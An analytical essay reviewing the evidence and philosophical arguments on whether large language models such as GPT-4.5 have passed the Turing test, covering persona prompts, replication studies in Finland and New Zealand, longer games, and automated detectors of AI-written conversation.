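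Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider the Turing test particularly easy to game. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a Ukrainian boy, whose success they attribute to superficial conversational cues and gullible, non-expert judges. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is only partly fair. Both had a young persona that lowered expectations, but Goostman only had to convince 30% of its judges to be hailed as a success, while judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in almost three quarters of its games.

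They also mention medical studies in which models stayed accurate after researchers removed important information from the questions, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. A system that can answer a question without the information the answer should depend on is probably using a shortcut.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' most direct evidence about how LLMs reach judgments comes from the study of news sources. The LLMs often agreed with people but still gave confident answers when the evidence was mixed. People were more cautious, citing missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The researchers conclude that LLMs rely on what sounds plausible instead of weighing evidence, and they call the result "epistemia".

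The study supports their claim that agreement can hide a difference in process. But the researchers found that difference by observing how people and models behaved in harder cases. This is a reason to test systems more widely than a five-minute chat allows, but it doesn't show that behaviour is uninformative. A difference in process doesn't rule out intelligence either, as Block's Martians illustrate. The models' process seems to be worse, which does count against them, but this also shows up in their answers.

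### The Chinese Room and world models

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for understanding, even if the program's answers are perfect. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape and follows the rules to pass back other characters, which native speakers take for fluent answers. The person still doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer, because it also just follows rules for manipulating symbols.

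Searle's argument goes further than Block's, because Searle's rule book can be as sophisticated as any program, while Block's machine does almost no processing. Block therefore doesn't accept Searle's conclusion. He thinks some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent, if their internal states affected one another the way ours do.

Block also warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He had once described a robot controlled by an army of people and found it natural to say that the robot had no mind. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, the molecules bouncing around you wouldn't look like a mind either. Similarly, a common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and any understanding belongs to the whole.

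Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment already assumes that the room answers perfectly, so better answers from real machines can't refute him. When a contributor to Leiter Reports declared that the abilities of LLMs had left the Chinese Room "in tatters", Leiter asked for an argument.

Chen and colleagues reject the charge that LLMs lack a model of the world. They say that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". On this view, an LLM that can say what would happen to a full cup if someone turned it upside down has the relevant piece of a world model. Ali Hasan objected that this conflicts with Searle's argument, because the Chinese Room could answer such counterfactual questions too, and that Chen and colleagues don't address the conflict.

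By this definition, Block's machine would have an excellent world model, because its list would include sensible answers to every counterfactual question that anyone could type in an hour. Yet the machine contains only sentences that its programmers wrote, so the definition is too weak if having a world model is supposed to be a sign of understanding. Chen and colleagues could reply that a system of realistic size can answer so many questions only by representing how the world works. That inference is plausible, but it treats the world model as something inside the system that explains the answers, while the definition treats it as the ability to give them.

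Rapaport also wants a system's knowledge to form an organized model of the relevant parts of the world, and the system to answer on the basis of that model. Citing a 2026 study of how LLMs learn logical rules, he allows that LLMs may form models of some kind but doubts that they use them. Researchers can investigate this by changing an internal state that seems to record, for example, that a cup is upside down, and seeing whether the LLM's answers about the water change accordingly. A contributor to Leiter Reports who recommended work of this kind cited results both for and against systematic world models.

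The statistician Gary Smith looked for gaps in the models' answers by asking LLMs to draw a possum with labelled body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A computer-vision specialist replied that developers had mostly added image components to existing language models, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. If the specialist is right, the mislabelling shows a flaw in how the image and language components were combined more than an inability to represent an animal.

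### Feser's case that no behaviour would be enough

Edward Feser draws on Searle in Catholic World Report and takes the most uncompromising position. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He argues that all algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols, which Searle called syntax, and never to their meaning, or semantics. The word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word can often write as if it grasped the concept. When the word doesn't express that concept, the program may make a mistake. More data can fix the mistake, but in Feser's view this only makes the simulation more convincing.

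Feser compares LLMs to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller. However astonishing their tricks are, we know they aren't real magic because they rely on sleight of hand and other ordinary methods. Nobody reaches this conclusion by weighing the evidence from a particular show. Feser thinks the same is true of AI, so he rejects the idea that the dispute is about the best explanation of the evidence. Maudlin treats the way a system came about as part of the evidence, whereas Feser thinks the method alone rules out intelligence, so no future performance could change the answer.

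A reader commented under the article that Feser offers no meaningful way to tell real intelligence from a very sophisticated simulation, and that people also reveal gaps in their understanding when someone trips them up. The comparison with magic is also weak. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because real magic would require something beyond ordinary physical causes, but the two sides disagree about whether ordinary physical causes can produce intelligence. Neurons also respond to chemical and electrical signals and not to what they mean, yet people with brains made of neurons understand one another. Feser could answer that human thought involves more than the brain's physical activity, but his conclusion would then depend on a theory of the human mind, and the details of how LLMs work would add little to it.

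### Rapaport's two kinds of judge

Rapaport thinks much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether LLMs have passed the Turing test, whether they passed in the right way, and whether they are intelligent. He considers the first badly formed because there are many Turing-like tests and the result depends on who is judging.

Rapaport borrows a distinction from Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A "credulous" judge chats with a system and takes it for intelligent because nothing seems wrong, while an "incredulous" judge has views about what intelligence involves and looks for what is missing. Rapaport lists 18 things an incredulous judge might look for, including the ability to revise beliefs, act without a prompt, learn from experience and care about the truth. He thinks LLMs have passed with credulous judges but not yet with incredulous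 ones.

The San Diego interrogators don't fit neatly into either group. They knew that one witness was a machine and, unlike a credulous judge, were trying to identify it. But they had only five minutes, most of them made small talk, and they had to decide which witness was human, not which was intelligent. Their verdicts are little evidence of how GPT-4.5 would do against Rapaport's list.

Rapaport is closer to Turing than to Block on whether the process behind a system's output matters. Because a judge sees only the output, Rapaport would accept mindless "donkey work" as sufficient if it satisfied every requirement of an incredulous judge. He also thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people believe LLMs are intelligent, because people who believe this tend to trust the systems' output. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, he read in Google's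 AI overview that Grier was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found that the overview had combined information about two men with the same name.

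## Whether the result holds with other prompts, longer chats and other judges

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. The researchers who wrote the persona had already learned from many earlier attempts what interrogators find convincing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, argue that whoever writes such a prompt puts their own knowledge of a culture and of language models into it. It is then hard to say how much of a pass is due to the model and how much to the prompter. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, suspected something similar about GPT-4's pass in 2024. The terse, slangy young person in that prompt reminded them of Eugene Goostman, the chatbot whose supposed youth and nationality had made judges more forgiving.

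Jones and Bergen reply that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass. Every AI system needs programming or instructions, and ELIZA's replies also follow rules that a person wrote. An LLM with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Engineers could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it behaved the same way without a prompt. Jones and Bergen think this wouldn't substantively change the conclusion.

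The reply is convincing if the question is whether a machine can pass, because a bot that fools people does so whoever wrote its instructions. It is less convincing if the pass is meant to show the model's own intelligence, because fine-tuning would only move the researchers' knowledge from the prompt into the model. GPT-4.5 also did badly without the persona, even though the short prompt stated the goal.

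Jones and Bergen accept that this matters, because it suggests even very capable models can't easily work out for themselves which behaviour will look human.

### A prompt that the model wrote itself

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. They described the study to the model in a few sentences and had it write a prompt that would make a language model answer credibly as the imitator. The character it wrote had a lot in common with the San Diego persona. It was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone and tried to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. It could leave sentences unfinished, forget details and dodge questions.

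ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently describe what it takes to appear human, so Jones and Bergen's conclusion may no longer hold for newer models. But the comparison with GPT-4.5 isn't quite fair. Asking a model to write a prompt makes it plan its performance in advance, and GPT-4.5 had no separate planning step. Researchers had also published several Turing test prompts by then, and ChatGPT 5.2's training data may have included them. ChatGPT 5.2 never took the test without its prompt, so nobody knows how much the prompt helped.

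Segersven and Henttonen had predicted in their preregistration that the model would fail. Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language of most published writing. Finns are also heavy users of AI and might recognize its style. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

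Each participant judged one game while serving as the human respondent in another, on the same screen. The judge typed a question to both a person and the model, and their answers appeared together so that the judge couldn't use reply speed to tell them apart. The judge then chose which respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict based on the whole exchange.

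Segersven and Henttonen counted verdicts with the lowest confidence rating as undecided and calculated an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong and 0 at chance. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided:

IR = (17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03

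The 178 verdicts on single questions gave almost the same result, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02. Without undecided verdicts, the ratio is twice the share of correct verdicts minus one. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in San Diego means that 27% of verdicts were correct, so its identification ratio would be about −0.46. ChatGPT 5.2 did about as well as the Finnish respondents, whereas GPT-4.5 did much better than the people it competed against.

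"Level" is a loose description of a result based on only 36 final verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, which corresponds to judges being right 35% to 68% of the time. Judges who could identify the human in two out of three games might well have produced the same result. ChatGPT 5.2 passed because the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, and that rule is easy to satisfy in a small experiment. The study also had no weak machine such as ELIZA to show how hard the judges were trying. Their mistakes did have a pattern, though, since many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

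For every question, the software gave the model the length of the human's answer, but not the answer itself, and instructed it to write about the same amount. This stopped judges from spotting the machine simply because it wrote more, but it also gave the model an advantage, because a human impostor would not have this information about their rival. Segersven and Henttonen don't know how much this mattered and suggest running games with and without the length matching.

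The Finnish study makes it unlikely that LLMs can pass only in English, with American judges and a prompt written by specialists. It is much weaker evidence that people can't tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a Finn.

### Fifteen-minute games

The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, hardly more than the four or so messages each interrogator sent each witness in San Diego. The Finnish judges asked their questions while answering someone else's.

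In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators did somewhat better against LLaMa when the game went on longer, but there was no clear relationship across all the systems. To test duration more directly, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific participants for a preregistered study in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes and nobody could give an early verdict. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which had been retired, and used the same persona prompt.

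| AI witness | Win rate in 5 minutes (Prolific workers) | Win rate in 15 minutes (Prolific workers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, persona | 75.5% | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 64.7% | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

Both language models passed again. GPT-5 also did better than chance, but only just, with a *p*-value of 0.023 that rose to 0.05 after a correction for testing two models. The longer games therefore give much less support than the shorter ones to the claim that a machine can seem more human than real people.

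GPT-5's score was 16 points below GPT-4.5's, but because the models differ, we can't tell whether the extra time was responsible. LLaMa and ELIZA are a better comparison because they were in both studies. In the 15-minute study, LLaMa scored 9 points lower and ELIZA almost 11. Either drop could be due to chance, but both scores fell, so longer games may have helped interrogators a little. The later group, which played months after the first, may also have had more practice at reading machine-written text. Within the 15-minute study, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the others.

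Tripling the length of the games from five to 15 minutes did not make models with the persona prompt easy to identify as AI. The study had no games without the persona, so it can't show whether a model with only the short prompt would do worse over 15 minutes.

### GPT-4-Turbo's failure in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury. They thought earlier experimenters had departed from Turing's instructions, so they tried to follow them as closely as possible. The interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and ended the game by labeling one "human" and the other "computer". There was no time limit. The researchers turned away pairs who knew each other. They also kept members of the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the computer, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not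 be experts on machines.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. In their interpretation, a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%) and GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, in 36 of 37 (97%).

Temtsin and colleagues partly blame the five-minute limit for earlier passes. Their own games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five minutes. But they found no relationship between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. Only one interrogator was wrong in the games with the computer, so they could hardly have found a relationship there. For tests that use chance as the benchmark, they recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes, and the 15-minute study falls within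 that range. GPT-5 and LLaMa passed in about the time that interrogators in New Zealand took to identify GPT-4-Turbo, so time is unlikely to explain the difference.

The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed. Its prompt asked for formal language, nearly the opposite of the San Diego persona, and, oddly, for frequent grammatical errors as well. The model was also told to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing. An LLM can't time its own messages, and Temtsin and colleagues don't mention any software that delayed them. If the replies arrived immediately, their speed alone could have revealed that they came from a machine.

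Following Turing's procedure closely is a good way to find out whether a particular model with a particular prompt can pass, but it doesn't make the answer apply to other models. The experiment did support Jones and Bergen's choice to compare machines with chance. Because 43% was not significantly different from 50%, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that researchers can skip the game between a man and a woman.

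### Judges who share something with the human

For about two decades, sociologists have used the imitation game to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. Segersven and Henttonen draw on this work to argue that the result depends on both the impostor, who needs to sound like a member, and the judges, who need to know what gives an outsider away. Strangers from the general public have little in common to ask about, which makes the judge's job harder.

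A Turing test among rock climbers that Segersven and Arminen published in 2025 fits this account. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear, or about the discipline of training. In San Diego, though, questions about human experience were among the least useful. The difference may be that the climbers were asking about something they knew well, so a plausible but generic answer was not enough. Newer models may describe a frightening climb better.

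Harnad's Total Turing Test of 1989 goes further and requires a physical robot. The Loebner Prize organizers made passing it the condition for their top award because some chatbots conversed well without showing any capacity for thought. Temtsin and colleagues know of no technology that could pass it.

The San Diego undergraduates found that common ground doesn't always help judges identify a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues went further, using judges who knew the person the machine was imitating. Their system, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitated the study's lead author, and the judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues. It could search an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations, and its prompt included a personality profile, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

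In 20 rounds against the real author, the judges chose him 13 times and the machine 7 times. In another 10 rounds, the machine competed with friends pretending to be the author, and the judges chose the machine 7 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that so few rounds could reveal only a large effect. Each round also had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", so the judges couldn't use much of what they knew about the author.

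People are not always good at this task, even when no machine is involved. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play among themselves, and interrogators identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds.

The table compares the three-party tests by how often judges picked the machine over the human.

| Study | Model | Who wrote the prompt | Duration | Judges | Picked the machine |
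|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, persona | GPT-4.5 | Researchers | Up to 5 minutes | US undergraduates and Prolific workers | 73% of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen, no persona | GPT-4.5 | Researchers (two sentences plus background) | Up to 5 minutes | The same groups | 36% of 141 |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 | Researchers (same persona) | 15 minutes | Prolific workers | 59% of 150 |
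| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | The model, plus a rule on length | No limit; about five questions | Finnish volunteers | 44% of 36 (8% undecided) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Researchers | No limit; 14 minutes on average | University members who were not AI experts | 3% of 37 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Researchers, with the author's own data | Up to 10 minutes | Friends and colleagues of the author | 35% of 20 |

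The only two studies in the table that differ in just one respect are the pair with and without the persona. The prompt is therefore the condition that researchers have most clearly shown to matter.

Other formats have produced mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models in anonymous groups of four for three-minute chats, then asked every member, human or machine, who the humans were. Nobody knew how many humans to expect. Participants still sometimes mistook a model for a person.

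Passing as human seems to be harder for machines in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of systems that converse aloud, human judges classified dialogues correctly 73% of the time. The match with GPT-4.5's figure is a coincidence, and the two mean nearly opposite things, since GPT-4.5's 73% is how often judges mistook it for the human. Nine AI models given the same task of classifying dialogues averaged 45%.

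### Experts, rewards and practice

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of individual people, points out that the well-known Turing test passes came from short text chats with strangers who weren't recruited for their skill at exposing machines. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. In their study, participants who reported knowing more about LLMs were no more accurate, but those participants weren't necessarily specialists who study how models fail. If specialists could identify GPT-4.5, that would show that detectable differences exist, but it wouldn't mean the model had failed Turing's test, because Turing said experts should be kept off the jury.

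Practice might also help judges. *Identity from the Outside* cites an earlier experiment in which experienced judges seemed to do better. In the five-minute study, the number of games an interrogator had completed was related to accuracy among Prolific workers but not among undergraduates. However, neither group saw the right answers until the end, so they had little to learn from. Jones and Bergen suggest letting people practise with feedback.

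Rewards for accuracy are almost as poorly tested. The San Diego participants received the same pay or course credit however well they judged. In New Zealand they received credit or a 10-dollar voucher, and in Finland they entered a raffle for four gift cards. Wellyanto and colleagues paid $5 to an interrogator who guessed correctly, but in the games between human friends. Rahimov and colleagues paid a bonus in games against a machine, but the machine was a very small model. Offering a large reward for identifying a leading model with a good persona would be a simple experiment, and it would address the suspicion that some interrogators weren't trying.

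The largest gap in the evidence is hours-long conversations. In these, a model has to keep its invented life consistent for longer, and an interrogator has time to return to an earlier answer or set a longer task. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more would be more demanding and would better show whether a model could sustain a long fraud.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test of this length by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor expected computers to fail because they don't understand subtle human experiences and emotions. The model in the climbing test seemed to lack this understanding.

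Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold text interviews with one computer and three people they don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. A judge therefore spends about 48 times as long on each candidate as in a five-minute San Diego game, where the judge split the time between two witnesses.

The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median of at least two of the three people. For example, a computer ranked 2, 3 and 3 has a median of 3, so it meets this condition if the people's medians are 4, 2 and 1.

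A computer can satisfy the ranking rule without seeming more human than most people. Two of the four candidates always satisfy it, and ties can let in more, so a computer that judges could not tell from the others would satisfy it at least half the time. The rules also let candidates invent their life stories, so a computer could use a persona. The test is stricter mainly because it is longer and because a committee with a representative from each side picks the judges and could choose people who are good at exposing machines. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer has to pass.

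After news reports that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted a transcript. He has written of an era of "premature announcements" but still considers the test, with the right rules, a proper measure of human-level intelligence. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would win the bet for Kurzweil, and their combined forecast has stood at 85%. The bet remains open, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules.

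## Whether the conversations were really indistinguishable

Jones told UC San Diego that it is relatively easy to prompt models like GPT-4.5 to be "indistinguishable from humans". In the published paper, Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party format justifies the word "indistinguishable". They write that a machine that does well in a two-party test might merely be easy to mistake for a human, but one that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human.

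The interrogators' verdicts don't prove that the conversations were indistinguishable. Suppose a machine used slang in every message and the human witnesses never did. If half the interrogators took slang as a sign of a human and half took it as a sign of a machine, the machine would win half its games, even though a single slang word would be enough to identify it.

### Missing traces and unread traces

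Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why judges fail. In a failure of encoding, machine text and human text are too alike for any judge, however skilled, to beat chance. In a failure of readout, the text contains traces of its source, but the judge overlooks or misreads them, so a better judge could succeed with the same text. Both can produce the same Turing test score, but only a failure of encoding would show that the machine's output matches a human's.

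It is also easier to prove that the judges missed traces of the machine in its text than to prove that there were none. Any method that reliably picks out the machine's text shows that the traces exist, but when a method fails, a better one might still find them.

Zhao and colleagues looked for such traces in answers to the Strange Stories, short tales about lies, irony and misunderstandings that psychologists use to test how well people understand what others are thinking. People and OpenAI models both answered questions about the characters. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the AI by its reasoning errors, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story. They had 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

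The judges were 3,824 people recruited through Prolific, who each saw one pair of answers. Half had to say which answer came from a human, and half which came from an AI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged under the same instructions, each seeing only the pairs that included its own answers.

The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's, with fewer typos. GPT-5 came closer to human writing, with answers about as long as people's, but it used denser punctuation and made fewer typos.

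### How well people and models read the traces

Zhao and colleagues report the judges' performance as *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity. A plain percentage can mislead when judges have a habit, such as usually choosing the first answer, and *d′* separates that habit from their ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains it as the distance between the averages of two overlapping bell curves, measured in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell the answers apart has a *d′* of 0, and one who systematically gets them the wrong way round has a negative *d′*.

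Suppose the task is to find the human answer. Let *H* be how often judges say "first" when the human answer does come first, and *F* how often they say "first" when it comes second. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

| Judge | Author of the AI answers | *d′* when looking for the human | *d′* when looking for the AI |
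|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

A judge who has no preference for either position and is right with probability *p* has *H* = *p* and *F* = 1 − *p*. That makes *d′* equal to 2*z*(*p*), so one can recover *p* by halving *d′* and reversing *z*. People's 0.27 becomes 0.135, which corresponds to being right about 55% of the time. Their 0.77 corresponds to 65%, and GPT-5's 2.01 to 84%. (Researchers often divide *d′* by √2 when judges choose between two alternatives, which would turn 0.27 into 58%, but Zhao and colleagues do not.)

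These percentages are probably a little low. Zhao and colleagues calculated *d′* separately for each pair of answers, from only eight judgments per task, and applied a standard correction that keeps *d′* from becoming infinite when every judgment is right. With this correction, eight correct judgments out of eight give a *d′* of only about 2.56, which converts to 90%. The correction therefore understates GPT-5's ability more than people's.

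People did slightly better than chance with GPT-5's answers, but far worse than the text made possible. They also did better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human, although every pair contained one of each and so the two instructions ask for the same information. GPT-5 showed no reliable difference between the two instructions. Jones and Bergen only asked their interrogators in San Diego to pick the human, the instruction that people handled worse here, so their results can't show whether the wording helped GPT-4.5.

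GPT-4's −1.11 is an extreme case of misreading a real clue, the length of the answers. When GPT-4 had to find the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually its own.

### Clues that had gone out of date

Zhao and colleagues also found that people judging GPT-5's answers still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. The judges made little use of punctuation and typos. The researchers suggest that people had formed their idea of AI writing from earlier models and not revised it.

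They found some support for this among judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week. When looking for the AI, these judges were more accurate than the others and relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. They weren't more accurate when looking for the human, which may be why chatbot use didn't predict accuracy in San Diego, where the human was always the target.

The judges' explanations only partly reflected how they had decided. GPT-5 named many of the features that influenced its choices, but it sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, but when choosing, it treated detail as a sign of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly.

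People can miss signs that they are reading a computer's words until someone points them out. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students 20 medical dialogues, with a doctor playing the patient in half and GPT-4o in the other half. Half of the students first read a short hint that the computer tends to be more formal, avoids "um" and "ah", seldom repeats words and sometimes gives longer answers. Overall accuracy was 55% without the hint and 68% with it. Students without the hint recognized 32% of the GPT-4o dialogues, compared with 52% for those who had it.

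A few sentences of advice helped identify some of what the students had missed, though nearly half of the machine dialogues still passed as human. The advice was specific to this material. Few people type "um" in a chat, and the San Diego persona was neither formal nor long-winded.

The Strange Stories test also differed from the San Diego games, because judges saw single answers and couldn't ask questions, and the models weren't told to imitate a person. A persona prompt might have removed some of the traces, so the 92.5% figure is weak evidence of how detectable GPT-4.5 was in conversation.

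### Detectors and the 2025 transcripts

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), by Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, reuses transcripts of the five-minute San Diego games. It includes only the games in which both conversations had at least 50 words, which left 557 pairs, about half of the total. Each pair contains one interrogator's chats with a human and with an AI, and the task is to say which witness was human.

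Stuart Watt introduced the idea of using a machine as the judge in 1996, when he proposed an "inverted" Turing test. He wanted to know whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do, so the machine would pass by judging as well as people and no better. Several of the systems that Hager and colleagues tried judged much better than people did.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, classified 89% of the pairs correctly when given only the witnesses' messages. With no examples to learn from, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified 76% correctly. The original interrogators were right in 55% of the same games.

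| Judge | All 557 games | AI with the persona (271) | AI without a persona, including ELIZA (286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 93% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 40% | 69% |

The persona prompt worked on the two language models as well as on people. They were almost always right without it but only modestly better than chance with it, by about three standard errors for Opus and two and a half for GPT-5.5. The prompt had little effect on GPTZero. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as measuring how likely a language model would be to produce each piece of the text, and the persona evidently didn't hide that pattern.

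GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA's clumsy templates are obviously mechanical to anyone who follows the conversation, but they don't resemble the output of a language model. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects LLMs more than it detects AI in general.

Some machines were poor judges. DetectGPT, an open-source detector, scored 46%, no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 47% without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-3.5 scored 40%. In the speech experiment in *Human or Machine?*, the best of the nine AI judges was right 63% of the time, still worse than people, and several judges called most of the dialogues human. But other judges could identify the machine from the transcripts, so the transcripts must contain traces that distinguish it from a person.

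### Whether the detectors had an unfair advantage

The best judges were models released after the ones they were judging. Hager and colleagues point out that these judges' training data may have included text by GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and so taught them to recognize it. The transcripts were also online, so a later model might have trained on some of the games. If so, its score would overstate how well it could recognize a machine whose text was not in its training data.

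Another of their tests is less open to this suspicion. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model that predates GPT-4.5, on nine tenths of the labelled games, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process until every game had been tested. It was right 78% of the time. A simpler program that counted the witnesses' words was right 47% of the time, so the humans and machines differed in more than vocabulary.

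Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, reached a similar figure from the same 557 games with a method that is easier to inspect. They had GPT-5 rate each conversation on 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style", and fitted a formula to combine the ratings into one score. The formula classified each conversation as human or AI with 77% accuracy, without comparing two witnesses.

These classifiers could learn from hundreds of labelled games, many with the same 19-year-old character. An interrogator met GPT-4.5 with that persona once and didn't learn the outcome until the end, so even a careful interrogator could miss patterns that only become visible across many games. The interrogators also had to type questions in two chats against the clock, while the classifiers could process a finished transcript.

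But the interrogators could choose what to ask, which a reader of transcripts can't do. Hager and colleagues note that suspicious questions may draw out more revealing answers than ordinary conversation. The detectors might therefore do worse on chats where nobody suspects a machine.

Leaving out the shorter conversations raised the human scores modestly. Against the two models with the persona, interrogators were right about 35% of the time in all 1,023 games and 40% of the time in the longer conversations that Hager and colleagues kept. Leaving out the shorter conversations may also have raised the detectors' scores, since very short chats give a detector little to work with. However, Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy among the games they kept.

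### How a machine can seem more human than people

A machine can win more than half its games when interrogators notice a real difference between the witnesses but misinterpret it.

Suppose interrogators pick whichever witness writes more casually and toss a coin if there is no difference. Suppose also that the machine writes casually in 80% of games and human witnesses in 40%. The machine is the only casual writer in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of games and wins all of them. The two are alike in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of games, and the machine wins half of those. Its win rate is:

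0.48 + 0.44 / 2 = 0.70

These numbers are invented, but they show that a machine can approach GPT-4.5's score by exaggerating one habit that interrogators expect from humans. It wins more often as it exaggerates the habit further, even though this makes it less like real people.

Segersven and Henttonen found their Finnish judges making this mistake. In 23 of the 178 judgments on single questions, the judge cited colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human. Of those judgments, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. One answer used a colloquial verb form and left out a comma. The other suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the colloquial answer as the human's because of its style.

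Judgments based on language, including grammar and typos, had an identification ratio of −0.35, significantly worse than chance. Those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, did somewhat better than chance, at 0.14. Judgments based on what language models can and can't do had the highest ratio, 0.29, though with only 24 such judgments the advantage was not quite significant. So ChatGPT 5.2's overall result was even partly because clues that helped judges were offset by clues that misled them.

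In earlier imitation games between people, language was the most reliable way to expose an impostor. An outsider who knows a group's customs may still make mistakes in its everyday speech. The Finnish judges also relied on language to identify the machine, but its everyday Finnish was better than they expected.

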